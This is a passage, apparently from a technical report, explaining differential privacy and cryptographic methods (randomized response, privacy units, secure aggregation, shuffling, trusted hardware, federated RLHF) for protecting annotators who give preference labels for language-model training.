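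Randomized response is less accurate for rankings. Four answers can be ranked in 24 orders, and at an epsilon of 1, contributors report their true order 11% of the time. If the orders are equally popular, each has a true share of 4.2%, and an estimate of that share from 1,000 contributors has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points.

Warner suggested handling several classes with a separate yes-or-no question for each. Google's RAPPOR similarly turns the answer into a row of $K$ yes-or-no entries and randomises each one. Changing the answer changes two entries, so each entry gets half of epsilon. For the 24 orders, this lowers the standard error to 6.3 points, which is still larger than the share itself. Kairouz and colleagues show that even with the best local method, the number of contributors needed for a given squared error grows roughly in proportion to $K/\varepsilon^2$ when epsilon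 is at most 1.

The alternative is a larger epsilon. Kairouz and colleagues note that if epsilon equals the natural logarithm of $K$, people tell the truth about half the time, which they consider an intuitively reasonable form of deniability. For 24 orders, that epsilon is 3.2. It protects respondents from an observer who began with no idea of their answer, because the observer's belief in the reported order rises from 4% to only 51%. An observer who already gave the true order a 40% chance would be 94% sure after seeing it reported.

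### List experiments and the crosswise model

Survey researchers can also make answers deniable without a spinner. In a list experiment, people say how many items on a list apply to them, but not which. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) describes one from a 1991 American survey on race. Interviewers read one randomly chosen group a list of three things that might upset people, such as a higher petrol tax, and asked how many upset them. A second group heard the same three and a fourth, "a black family moving next door to you". The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people upset by the fourth item.

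A list experiment works only if adding the fourth item does not change how people react to the other three. It also fails to protect a respondent who is upset by all four items, because she has to answer "four", which reveals that the fourth item upsets her. A list experiment therefore does not satisfy local DP for any finite epsilon, since only some respondents could ever give that answer.

List experiments are also imprecise. In the 1991 survey, the standard error was 5 points, where a direct question would have given 0.7. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) calculated how much people must distort their direct answers before a list experiment becomes more accurate. The distortion has to exceed 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents and 3.9 points with 2,000, according to the corrected figures in *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. For the 1,000 workers,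 the threshold for Warner's design at an epsilon of 1 is only about 3 points. A list experiment also gives the collector only a count across several comparisons, which doesn't show which of two answers won.

*Two new models for survey sampling with sensitive characteristic* (Yu, Tian and Tang, 2007) introduced the crosswise model, which comes closer to what a collector needs. It pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one and asks only whether the two answers are the same or different. In Jann's example for researchers, the harmless question is whether your mother's birthday is in January or February, and the sensitive one is whether you have ever falsified data. About one person in six has a mother born in those months, so someone who has falsified data answers "different" with a probability of about five in six, and someone who hasn't does so with a probability of about one in six.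 This is Warner's design with a birthday in place of the spinner, and its epsilon is about 1.6. The harmless question must be unrelated to the sensitive one, and the probability of answering "yes" to it must not be exactly one half, or the answers would carry no information.

But other people can look up a birthday. A colleague who knows when the respondent's mother was born can work out the sensitive answer with certainty. A spinner avoids this problem, provided that nobody else sees the result and nobody records it.

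### An answer that isn't yours

The forced-answer design requires some people to state a preference they don't hold. *Honest by Chance* (2002), an interview study whose abstract reports on 11 social service clients, found that all 11 had trouble giving false answers when the dice required it, and that some cheated. In *Towards Understanding Differential Privacy* (2017), Bullek, Garboski and colleagues let 228 people choose between spinners that required a truthful answer 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, before a final sensitive question. More than three quarters chose the most private spinner (40%). But more than twice as many people chose the least private spinner (80%) as the middle one, and several of those who chose the least private said they didn't like to lie.

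A forced "yes" may feel like a lie to the person saying it, even though it doesn't deceive the collector, because everyone involved knows the rule. Warner's original spinner avoids this problem because each worker truthfully reports whether the spinner's result matches her preference. Software that reverses labels after an honest click also avoids it, but the contributor then has to trust a program she can't inspect.

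Neither removes the objection that, at an epsilon of 1, about 269 of the 1,000 workers will have a label on file that favours the answer they rejected. The collector can correct for this across the group, but cannot recover any individual worker's actual choice.

### An outsider who ignores the rule

Deniability works only on people who know about the randomisation and take it into account. A manager who finds the file and reads every "yes" as a confession will be right about 292 workers, who gain nothing from the noise, and wrong about 161 others, who would have had a harmless "no" on file without it. Stronger privacy increases the number of wrongly suspected workers, from 11 at an epsilon of 4 to 227 at an epsilon of 0.5.

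People seem to anticipate this. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (Vosgerau et al., 2018) found in nine experiments that the noise can make respondents worry that others will mistake an innocent answer for an admission.

In the crosswise model, an answer of "different" doesn't look like a confession to anyone who hasn't looked up the two questions. Warner's spinner has the same advantage if the file stores "yes, it matched" rather than the preference this suggests. Preference labels normally identify a winner and a loser, so a reader who has never heard of randomized response will take them literally. The collector could store the reversal probability next to each label, but a thief can delete that column before passing the file on.

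### Feedback in free text

Randomized response needs a list of possible answers, which written comments don't have. Even if comments were only ten words long, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000, there would be $10^{30}$ possible sequences. At an epsilon of 1, the chance of a comment being reported unchanged would be practically zero, and its replacement would nearly always be gibberish.

Kairouz and colleagues have a method for answers that nobody can list in advance. It uses hash functions, which map any text to one of a small number of codes, and then randomises the code. The collector can then estimate how often people send a text that it already has in mind. This is useful for answers that many people share, such as the address of a browser's home page, but less so for written comments, because two people rarely write the same one.

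A collector can instead offer a short list of reasons, such as "too judgemental" or "ignores the legal risk", and randomise the contributor's pick with the $K$-option method. The list will miss reasons the collector didn't anticipate, like the request to include the Islamic context in an answer about polygyny in Senegal. If the collector also keeps the comment box, a worker may write "I chose the first steps because my manager would never listen", which reveals her preference even if the randomiser changed her recorded choice.

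## What is protected: one label, one record or one person

A DP guarantee limits how much the output can be affected by the difference between two neighbouring datasets. Whoever designs the method decides how neighbours may differ, so you can't tell from an epsilon of 1 alone what is protected. For example, a randomiser that flips a worker's label with the right probability gives that label an epsilon of 1, but her other labels on the same subject can undo much of that protection.

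### What neighbours may differ in

Chowdhury and colleagues protect only the label, so their neighbouring datasets differ in the label of a single comparison. Jiang and colleagues define their version, "preference privacy", for one DPO example. The neighbour of $(x, y_w, y_l)$ is $(x, y_l, y_w)$, which has the same prompt and answers but the opposite winner.

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) protects the whole record, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a label. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one such record.

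A third choice is to protect the person. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) applied this to people's typing histories, because someone may type the same sensitive phrase several times. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) applied it to preference labels in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They assume each of $n$ people gives $m$ labels, and neighbouring datasets can differ in all $m$ labels from one person.

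For the man with HIV who labels twenty prompts about sexual health, these choices have different consequences:

| Unit of privacy | What the guarantee covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| One label | Which answer he preferred in one comparison | The prompt, the answers, his other 19 labels and the fact that he took part |
| One record | The prompt, answers and label of one comparison | His other 19 records |
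| All of one person's labels | His 20 preferences together | The prompts, the answers and the fact that he took part |
| Everything one person gave | His 20 records together | What other people's data reveal about him |

### When the prompt gives the illness away

Cho and Sun illustrate the weakness of label privacy with a message to a chatbot. The writer is a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who was diagnosed with early-onset Parkinson's disease two years ago. The message describes hand tremors and poor sleep, and asks about switching from Azilect to another type of drug.

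Suppose the chatbot offers two answers and the engineer picks the more reassuring one. With an epsilon of 0.1 for the label, an observer could learn almost nothing about which answer the engineer picked. But both neighbouring datasets contain the engineer's message word for word, so the trained model could reproduce it without breaking the guarantee. Deleting the prompt and keeping the answers wouldn't prevent this, because the chatbot's reply in the example opens by repeating the age group, the disease and the drug.

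Jiang and colleagues treat the prompt and answers as public, and acknowledge that their definition is insufficient when the text itself is sensitive. The definition suits a dataset in which annotators choose between model-written summaries of public Reddit posts, but not a user's own conversation.

The list of contributors can be sensitive even if the prompts are harmless. If all the contributors are patients of one clinic, for example, the list identifies them as patients. Label privacy doesn't hide who is on the list, because its neighbouring datasets differ only in one label.

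Protecting the whole record is harder, since randomized response doesn't work on free text. The usual tool is DP-SGD, which adds noise during training. For each record, the trainer computes a gradient, the change to the model's parameters that would best fit that record. It clips (shortens) any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$, then adds noise in proportion to $C$ to the combined update. Cho and Sun use this noise only when training the reward model. The collector can then use the reward model to choose among answers without increasing epsilon, as long as it doesn't use the data again. But this is central DP, so the collector still holds the engineer's message.

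### One conviction, two hundred choices

Suppose the worker who favours unions labels 200 comparisons about strikes, pay and dismissals, and chooses every label according to that view. The collector randomises each label with an epsilon of 1 and stores the randomised labels under her worker number.

If the protected item is one label, the collector can truthfully describe the whole file as having an epsilon of 1. This follows from parallel composition, which Cho and Sun describe. When separate mechanisms each handle a separate part of the data, the combined guarantee is only as weak as the weakest of them. But if the protected item is the worker, all 200 reports depend on it, so the epsilons add up under sequential composition and her guarantee can weaken to an epsilon of 200.

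An observer can exploit this by counting the reports. About 146 of the 200 will favour the union, against 54 if she held the opposite view. The chance that the majority would indicate the wrong side is about three in a trillion. Even if, before randomisation, she chose the pro-union answer only 70% of the time and an opponent chose it 30% of the time, the majority would identify her side with a probability of 99.6%.

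The simplest remedy is to give the worker a total epsilon of 1 and divide it equally among her 200 labels, so each gets 0.005. At that level, randomized response keeps her true choice 50.125% of the time. On average, 100.25 of the 200 collected labels would match her true choices, compared with 100 if each label were chosen by a coin flip.

Zhang and colleagues use advanced composition in their proofs, a finer rule that gives a better rate in exchange for a small $\delta$. With a $\delta$ of one in 100,000, it allows about 0.007 per label, so each label is still almost a coin toss.

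Dividing epsilon this way means that the more labels a person gives, the less the collector learns from all of them together. The last column of the table applies the earlier rule that a randomised label is worth $(2p-1)^2$ true ones, where $p$ is the chance that it is kept.

| Labels from one person | Majority reveals the conviction, at epsilon 1 per label | Chance of keeping each label, at epsilon 1 per person | Combined worth in true labels, at epsilon 1 per person |
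|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73.1% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 88% | 55.0% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 98% | 51.2% | 0.012 |
| 200 | Practically 100% | 50.1% | 0.001 |

A collector that relies on randomized response should therefore ask many people for one label each, although this means recruiting more people. Two hundred labels from 200 people are worth about 43 true labels, whereas 200 labels from one worker are worth a small fraction of one true label.

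Record-level guarantees weaken in the same way, and the $\delta$ that accompanies DP-SGD can grow even faster than epsilon. According to Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, a person with $k$ records gets

$$\varepsilon_{\text{person}} = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_{\text{person}} = \delta\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right).$$

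If each record has an epsilon of 1 and a $\delta$ of one in 100,000, someone with ten records has an epsilon of 10 and a $\delta$ of 0.13. With thirteen records, $\delta$ exceeds one and the formula gives no guarantee. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that tighter formulas exist for DP-SGD. Even with these, heavy contributors get weaker protection than occasional ones. The gap can be very large. In the emails from the energy company Enron that the paper uses for training, the median sender had two messages and the most prolific had 5,049.

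### Adding noise once per person

A collector that holds the true labels can protect a whole person with much less noise. Chua and colleagues tested a direct method, user-wise DP-SGD, which averages the gradients from each person's records, clips that average to length $C$ and adds noise in proportion to $C$. Someone with 50 records then has no more influence on an update than someone with one.

Zhang and colleagues try to reduce the noise further. Averaging many labels cancels out chance differences, so if people's labels come from the same underlying preferences, their average gradients should be close together. One person can then move the overall average only slightly, and a little noise is enough to hide that. Their method, AUP-RLHF, trains a reward model by repeating these steps:

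1. It draws a batch of people and averages each person's gradients into one.
2. It checks whether most of these averages lie within a distance $\tau$ of each other, adding noise to the check itself. If they don't, it stops.
3. It drops outliers. A person stays if at least two thirds of the batch lie within $2\tau$, and leaves if fewer than half do. In between, chance decides.
4. It averages the remaining gradients, adds noise in proportion to $\tau$ and updates the model.

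The distance $\tau$ can shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so more labels per person now help. For a reward model with $d$ parameters, Zhang and colleagues derive how the error caused by privacy grows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

$$\text{randomized response: } \frac{d\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{AUP-RLHF: } \frac{d\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{m}\,n\,\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{lower limit for any method: } \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{m}\,n\,\varepsilon}.$$

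If each person provides four times as many labels, the first error doubles and the second halves. The new method is still a factor of $d$ above the lower limit, and the proof assumes a simple reward model that adds up fixed features of an answer. In practice, the researchers came close to this assumption by training only the last layer of an existing network.

They also compared the amount of noise that their method and user-wise DP-SGD add when learning to judge summaries of Reddit posts:

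| Epsilon per person | AUP-RLHF, 5 labels each | User-wise DP-SGD, 5 labels each | AUP-RLHF, 50 labels each | User-wise DP-SGD, 50 labels each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 2.43 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Because the total number of labels is fixed, each update draws on fewer people when each person gives more labels, and the noise rises. The advantage disappears at an epsilon of 1 with 50 labels per person.

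For the full test, 1,800 users had 50 labels each. GPT-4 compared the resulting model's summaries with those of the same model before preference training. At an epsilon of 3, every private method won less than half of the comparisons, so the private feedback made the summaries worse. At an epsilon of 8, AUP-RLHF won 63% with the smaller of two base models, up from 39%. This epsilon covers all 50 of a person's labels together, which is a much stronger guarantee than an epsilon of 8 for each label, but in the worst case it still offers almost no protection.

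The method also depends on people's data being similar. Zhang and colleagues take their check and noise from a procedure that Chua and colleagues had already tested on the Enron emails and summaries of books. That procedure needed less noise than user-wise DP-SGD only if people's average gradients were within about a tenth of the clipping length of each other, but in these datasets they were about a full clipping length apart. Labels on shared prompts may be more similar than emails, but probably not on divisive subjects.

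Suppose a batch splits into two camps over abortion, 70% to 30%, and gradients are similar within each camp but very different between them. Only 58% of pairs of gradients are close, and the check requires about 80%, so training stops. If the split is 90% to 10%, then 82% of pairs are close and the batch will usually pass the check. The outlier rule then removes everyone in the smaller camp, because only a tenth of the batch is near them.

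User-level protection has nevertheless been used in products. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022) notes that Google had launched a language model trained on user data with a formal user-level guarantee. By a standard conversion, that guarantee corresponds to an epsilon of about 7 at a $\delta$ of one in 100,000.

### Twenty rewrites of one question

The World Values Survey experiment by Qi and colleagues shows how easy it is to lose track of which unit is protected. They had a language model rewrite each of 94 survey questions 20 times, then used the 1,500 rewrites of 75 questions for training. In the main experiment, the label for each rewrite is the median of a whole group's answers to the original question rather than one person's answer, so all 20 rewrites of a question start with the same label.

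Qi and colleagues define a record as one rewritten question with its label. They apply randomized response to each record separately and count the expected number of changed labels over all 1,500 records. Their neighbouring datasets differ in the label of one rewrite, while the labels of the other 19 stay the same. No respondent could cause this difference, because an answer that changes the median changes it for all 20 rewrites.

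The guarantee therefore weakens from an epsilon of 1 per rewrite to 20 for the median itself. With four possible answers, a single randomised label is correct 48% of the time, but someone who sees all 20 copies and picks the most common answer will be right nearly nine times in ten. Training can average out the noise across the same 20 copies, which may be part of why randomised response came closest to training without privacy in their results.

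Qi and colleagues also tested the exponential mechanism, which selects a label at random but strongly favours answers that many respondents gave. Their pipeline does this once per question, before the rewriting, and epsilon limits the effect of one respondent's answer. The two methods therefore protect different things at the same epsilon. They warn that equal epsilon values need not mean equal protection across their methods.

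The real danger to a respondent is smaller than these numbers suggest, since one answer among many rarely moves a median. But it can in the worst case, which DP is supposed to cover. A person who answered all 75 training questions could affect all 1,500 labels. Qi and colleagues say that epsilon should be multiplied by the number of records for such a person, but argue that the practical gap is limited because the records carry no identities. Removing names does not reduce the multiplier, however. Randomized response gave its best result at an epsilon of 16, which becomes 24,000 for this respondent. Drawing the noise once per question and copying the result to all 20 rewrites would cut the multiplier from 1,500 to 75.

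### What other people's data reveal

Even a strong user-level guarantee for the engineer doesn't cover what other people write about the engineer. The engineer's sister might ask the same chatbot how to support a sibling in the Bay Area who has Parkinson's and writes software, and that message counts as her data. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) points out that whole communities can also share a secret.

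A collector could widen the protected unit to a family. By the composition rule, protecting four people together at an epsilon of 1 requires an epsilon of about 0.25 for each person, which means adding more noise. Widening the unit to everyone with Parkinson's would defeat the purpose of collecting their feedback, because the trained model would barely depend on whether these patients preferred blunt or reassuring answers about side effects.

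## Cryptography and sealed hardware: hiding answers from the collector

Randomized response hides a worker's preference even from the collector, but it makes the count much less accurate. Suppose again that 1,000 workers compare the two answers on how to organise a union. If each worker's phone randomises her label at an epsilon of 1, the estimated number who prefer the first steps will typically be off by about 30. With central DP at the same epsilon, the count would typically be off by 1.4. With a million workers, the typical error would grow to about 960 with randomized response but stay at 1.4 with central DP.

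Central DP requires workers to trust the collector with their true labels. Cryptography and sealed processors can give the collector an accurate total without giving it the labels.

Even when cryptography hides the individual labels, the published result can reveal them. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of systems that combine cryptography with DP, distinguishes input confidentiality from output privacy. Input confidentiality means that nobody sees the individual labels during the computation, and cryptography can provide it. Output privacy means that the result reveals little about any one person, and it requires DP. Suppose only two workers vote, the cryptography is flawless, and the published total is one vote for the first steps. If one of them is the manager's informant and voted for talking to management, he can tell that his colleague voted for the first steps.

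### Splitting a vote between two servers

Secret sharing splits a number into random pieces that reveal nothing on their own. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) describes a two-server version. To share a secret number $x$, a phone picks a random number $r$, then sends $r$ to one server and $x - r$ to the other. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock.

Suppose three workers each vote 1 for the first steps or 0 for talking to management, and the arithmetic wraps around at 10. The first worker's phone randomly draws a 7 and sends it to server A. Server B gets $1 - 7 = -6$, which wraps around to 4.

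| | Vote | Share sent to server A | Share sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Second worker | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Third worker | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Total after wrapping | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the total. The two totals, 8 and 4, make 12, which wraps around to 2. The collector learns that two of the three workers preferred the first steps, and neither server has received a vote. The operator of server A can't learn anything about the worker's vote from the 7, because the phone was equally likely to draw any digit either way.

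This protection fails if the two operators combine their shares. They add 7 and 4, get 11, and know that the first worker voted 1. She can't attribute that vote to a spinner, because it was never randomised. A thief who breaks into both servers can also read her vote, and so can a court that orders both operators to hand over shares they have kept. A second server run by a subsidiary of the collector would therefore add little protection, while one run by a university or a workers' association abroad might add a lot. Capano and colleagues also describe versions with more servers, in which a set number of servers must pool their shares before anyone can read a vote.

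The servers also can't check whether a vote is valid. A dishonest worker could cast five votes by sending shares that add up to 5, unless the system requires a cryptographic proof that the hidden number is 0 or 1.

### When an exact total exposes someone

Suppose the servers publish a new total every evening. On Monday, 400 of 1,000 workers prefer the first steps. On Tuesday, one more worker votes and the total rises to 401, so anyone who knows who joined also knows her preference.

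*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes this weakness in a system that pharmaceutical companies used to train a shared model. If a company joins or leaves during training, an attacker can compare the model before and after and attribute the difference to that company. The project decided that DP would reduce accuracy too much and relied on secure sums and legal controls instead. That choice is reasonable for companies with lawyers and contracts, but much less so for annotators, who can't easily find out that someone has exposed them.

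The alternative is to add DP noise before anyone sees the total. Capano and colleagues compared 22 research papers and found that they differ in who adds the noise. A semi-trusted server that never sees the total can draw it, or several servers can draw it jointly under encryption. Most often, each contributor or server adds a small part of the noise, because this is the most efficient method.

With 1,000 workers and an epsilon of 1, each worker's part of the noise is so small that, on average, only about one worker would add anything other than zero. That would do almost nothing to hide a worker's vote if the collector could read her individual submission, so the privacy guarantee holds only if the cryptography does. The guarantee also weakens if many workers leave out their part of the noise.

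### Shuffling noisy labels

Shuffling keeps some of the deniability of randomized response and needs less cryptography. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) describes the usual steps. Each phone randomises its label, encrypts it so that only the collector can read it, and sends it to a separate organisation, the shuffler. The shuffler puts the encrypted labels in random order and passes them to the collector without the senders' names. The collector decrypts the labels but doesn't know who sent each one, as long as the shuffler doesn't reveal it.

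Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020) explain in *Hiding Among the Clones* why this strengthens the guarantee. Some of the other people's randomised reports are "clones", which look exactly as the worker's own report might have. With the forced-answer spinner at an epsilon of 1, about 538 of 1,000 workers report what is in effect a coin toss, and the number of "yes" reports among them varies by a dozen or so through chance, which hides one worker's real "yes".

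If $n$ people each randomise with a local epsilon of $\varepsilon_L$, the shuffled collection satisfies DP with an overall epsilon $\varepsilon$ for which

$$e^{\varepsilon} \approx 1 + 4\,(a-1)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n\,(a+1)}}, \quad \text{where} \quad a = e^{\varepsilon_L}.$$

*Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) gives this result with an extra term that is tiny for large $n$. With a local epsilon of 1 and a $\delta$ of one in a million, the overall epsilon is 0.49 for 1,000 people and 0.18 for 10,000. In large crowds, epsilon becomes about ten times smaller when the number of people grows a hundredfold, consistent with the square-root gain in *Amplification by Shuffling* (2018). The formula does not guarantee any gain below about 430 people.

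A collector can also use the gain to add less noise. With 10,000 workers, an overall epsilon of 1 allows a local epsilon of about 4.1, at which the phones reverse only 1.6% of labels. This makes the count far more accurate than purely local DP does at the same overall epsilon:

| Method, with 10,000 workers and an overall epsilon of 1 | Whom the workers must trust | Typical error from noise | What a breach of trust reveals |
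|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized response | No outside party | 96 people | Nothing more |
| Shuffling | The shuffler or the collector | 13 people | Each worker's label, of which 1.6% are reversed |
| Secret sharing with noise | At least one of the two servers | 1.4 people | Practically every true label |
| Central DP | The collector | 1.4 people | Every true label |

These figures assume that all 10,000 workers label the same comparison. In a typical training set, each comparison has only one or a few labels, and a label is useless for training unless the collector knows which comparison it belongs to. If the collector also knows which worker received that comparison, shuffling the labels doesn't hide who gave the label. Shuffling and vote-counting are therefore better suited to surveys in which many people judge the same few answers, such as OpenAI's study of public opinion, than to the large,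 varied datasets that train reward models.

### From counting votes to training a model

Training on varied comparisons still relies on addition. At each step, the trainer works out how each example would change the model and adds up the changes. In federated learning, each contributor's phone downloads the current model, trains it briefly on her labels and sends back only the resulting change, called an update. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) points out that the standard training methods need only sums of these updates.

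Her update can still give her away, because a collector that knows the two answers only has to check which way the update pushes the model. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give an example from phone keyboards, where some numbers in an update differ from zero only if the user has typed a particular word. Their protocol gives the server the sum and hides the individual updates:

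1. Every pair of phones agrees on a secret random mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.
2. Each phone also adds a private mask of its own. It splits the secrets behind its masks into shares and distributes these among the other phones.
3. The phones upload their masked updates, each of which looks like random numbers.
4. The server adds them up, and the pairwise masks cancel.
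5. The remaining phones send shares that let the server remove what is left: the private masks of phones that finished, and the uncancelled pairwise masks of phones that dropped out.

Without the private mask, a server could declare that a worker's phone had dropped out when its update was only late, collect the shares that undo her pairwise masks, and read her update. The private mask prevents this because the server would also need the shares that remove it, and honest phones never release both kinds of share for the same person.

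Encryption increases the amount of data only moderately. For 1,024 users who each send about a million numbers, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that traffic per phone rises from about 2.1 megabytes to 3.6, a factor of 1.73. The protocol still works if up to a third of the phones drop out. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), it also stays secure if an attacker controls up to a third of the phones and can see everything on the server. The larger practical problems are that phones have to stay online through several rounds of messages and that the server's computation grows with the square of the number of users.

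The protocol also doesn't stop a dishonest server from sending different models to different people. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that the server can use this to extract information about one person's data however many people take part, even if the aggregation itself is perfect. For example, it can send everyone except the target a model rigged to make their updates zero, so that the sum is the target's update. Phones could guard against this by checking that they have all received the same model.

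Even with an honest server, the sum of many updates can leak information about one of them if nobody adds noise. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) covers this leakage.

### Sealed processors that prove what they run

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so the collector's computer can process the data without the collector being able to read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the program it is running, which outsiders can check before they send any data. This check is called attestation.

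Google uses TEEs to find out how people use Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that transcribes speech. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe the system for a general audience, and Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, give the technical details. It handles transcripts from users who have switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone":

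1. The phone checks that Google's key service runs published code inside a TEE.
2. It encrypts a transcript and attaches a policy that lists which programs may process it and with what epsilon. The policy must appear in a public log, so Google can't quietly give one user a weaker one.
3. The key service releases the decryption key only to those programs, which also run in TEEs.
4. Gemma 3 4B, a small open language model, reads each transcript separately and assigns it a topic, such as a business meeting or a note to self.
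5. Another program counts the topics and adds noise. Google receives only the noisy counts.

A collector could use the same steps for written comments on model answers, which randomized response can't handle. A language model inside the TEE could sort the comments by the reason they give, and the collector would see roughly how many gave each reason. The collector could later change the categories without weakening the guarantee, because the noise protects the counts whatever the categories are. But like a fixed list of reasons, this method would miss any reason nobody had thought of.

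Lagzdin and Ramage give an epsilon of 1 per user. But according to the technical paper, the system treats every upload as a separate unit, so the figure holds for a user only if their phone sends just one upload in the period. Someone whose phone sent ten could have an epsilon of 10. Cheu and colleagues plan to let the system group uploads by person.

A sealed machine still needs differential privacy (DP), because exact totals can reveal one person's answer. Suppose the operator wants to know whether Alice's upload belongs to an embarrassing category. The operator can't open it, but can mix it with 99 fabricated uploads and subtract their known counts from the exact total for that category. Google's engineers also made the system's automatic tuning differentially private, because the operator could otherwise learn Alice's category from a setting tuned to the data.

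Users of such a system have to trust the chip maker and assume that it isn't colluding with the operator. They also have to trust that the seal doesn't leak. Cheu and colleagues say that their system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of an encrypted message or the time a program takes to run. Two days before Google's announcement, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirmed that researchers had read protected data by attaching hardware to a server's memory. AMD plans no fix, because it doesn't count physical attacks among the threats its SEV-SNP technology should withstand. Recorder's transcripts go through SEV-SNP processors. An outside hacker would struggle to get physical access to them, but the operator, whom the TEE is supposed to keep out, already has it.

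Google has since combined sealed hardware with cryptography in a design that *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) announced in May. Each phone sends a single encrypted message. The server can add up the messages without decrypting them, and a small committee of other phones helps it decrypt only the noisy total. All of this runs inside a TEE. If an attacker breaks into the TEE, the individual messages are still encrypted. Phones also no longer have to stay online for several rounds. Google's first announced use is measuring how well Android's on-device safety features work. The design only computes sums, so it can't replace the step in which a language model reads a transcript.

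### What researchers have built for preference labels

No company appears to have announced that it uses secret sharing, secure aggregation, shuffling or a TEE to collect preference labels for a language model. Researchers have built and tested parts of such a system, mostly in simulation.

*Private Rank Aggregation in Central and Local Models* (Alabi, Ghazi and colleagues, 2021) is a theoretical study of how accurately a collector can combine many people's rankings into one under DP. It analyzes the Kemeny method, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs. The method requires only a count, for each pair of answers, of how many people put one above the other. A ranking of four answers therefore becomes six yes-or-no votes, which two servers could add up as in the example above. But one person can change all six totals, so each total needs more noise than it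 would if each person cast only one vote.

*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes FedBis, a method for training a language model on people's preferences without collecting those preferences. Each person's device trains a "selector", a small language model that picks the better of two answers, and a server averages the selectors over many rounds. The server then uses the averaged selector to label new pairs of answers and trains the main model on those labels with DPO, so people's own prompts never leave their devices.

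They simulated this on public data. For a summarisation task, they split an existing set of human labels among the 53 annotators who gave them, and trained for 500 rounds with five annotators in each. Another language model compared the trained models' summaries with human ones. Gemma-2B, the smaller of the two main models, won 67% of comparisons before training and 87% after training with a half-billion-parameter selector. Training the main model directly on the devices with DPO instead lowered its win rate to 49%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the annotators' data contained too few answers like the model's own. The gains were much smaller in absolute terms on general questions, where Gemma-2B's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 2.4% to at most 4.6%.

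These results show that training can work when the labels stay on people's devices, but the privacy is incomplete. Each device sends its selector to the server, which could inspect it before averaging. Secure aggregation would prevent that, although with five people per round it would hide each person among only four others. A more elaborate version, FedBiscuit, trains several selectors for groups of people with different tastes. To form the groups, each device reports to the server how well every selector fits its owner's labels. If one selector favours answers that support unions, the server can infer that the people in that group probably support unions.

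Dividing people up this way may be unnecessary. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026), an overview, warns that a single shared reward model may be wrong for everyone when people disagree. But Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, found that such a model can be a good starting point. They simulated 40 people in four equal groups with opposite tastes, such as elementary or PhD-level explanations. The shared federated model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. After ten short training steps on each person's own device, it was right 93% of the time, slightly more often than models trained separately for each group. A model trained on everyone's pooled labels reached only 52% after the same ten steps.

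Their explanation is that the opposing preferences cancel out in the average, while agreement about which features distinguish the two answers remains. The advantage weakened when the groups were unequal, and the simulated people were more consistent than real ones. A personal reward model that stays on a phone can also choose answers for its owner, but the collector doesn't learn from it how to improve the model that everyone else uses.

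A more private version of FedBis looks feasible with existing techniques. Wu and colleagues already have devices exchange only a small add-on to the selector, and such an add-on can be the size that Bonawitz and colleagues planned for. FedBis would still need more participants in each round and enough noise to protect a person over hundreds of rounds.

### Why reading and training are harder than adding

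With secret sharing, servers can add two hidden numbers without communicating, because each server adds its own shares to get a share of the sum. To multiply, they have to exchange messages. Every layer of a language model also uses exponentials, divisions and comparisons, which the servers have to approximate with many additions and multiplications.

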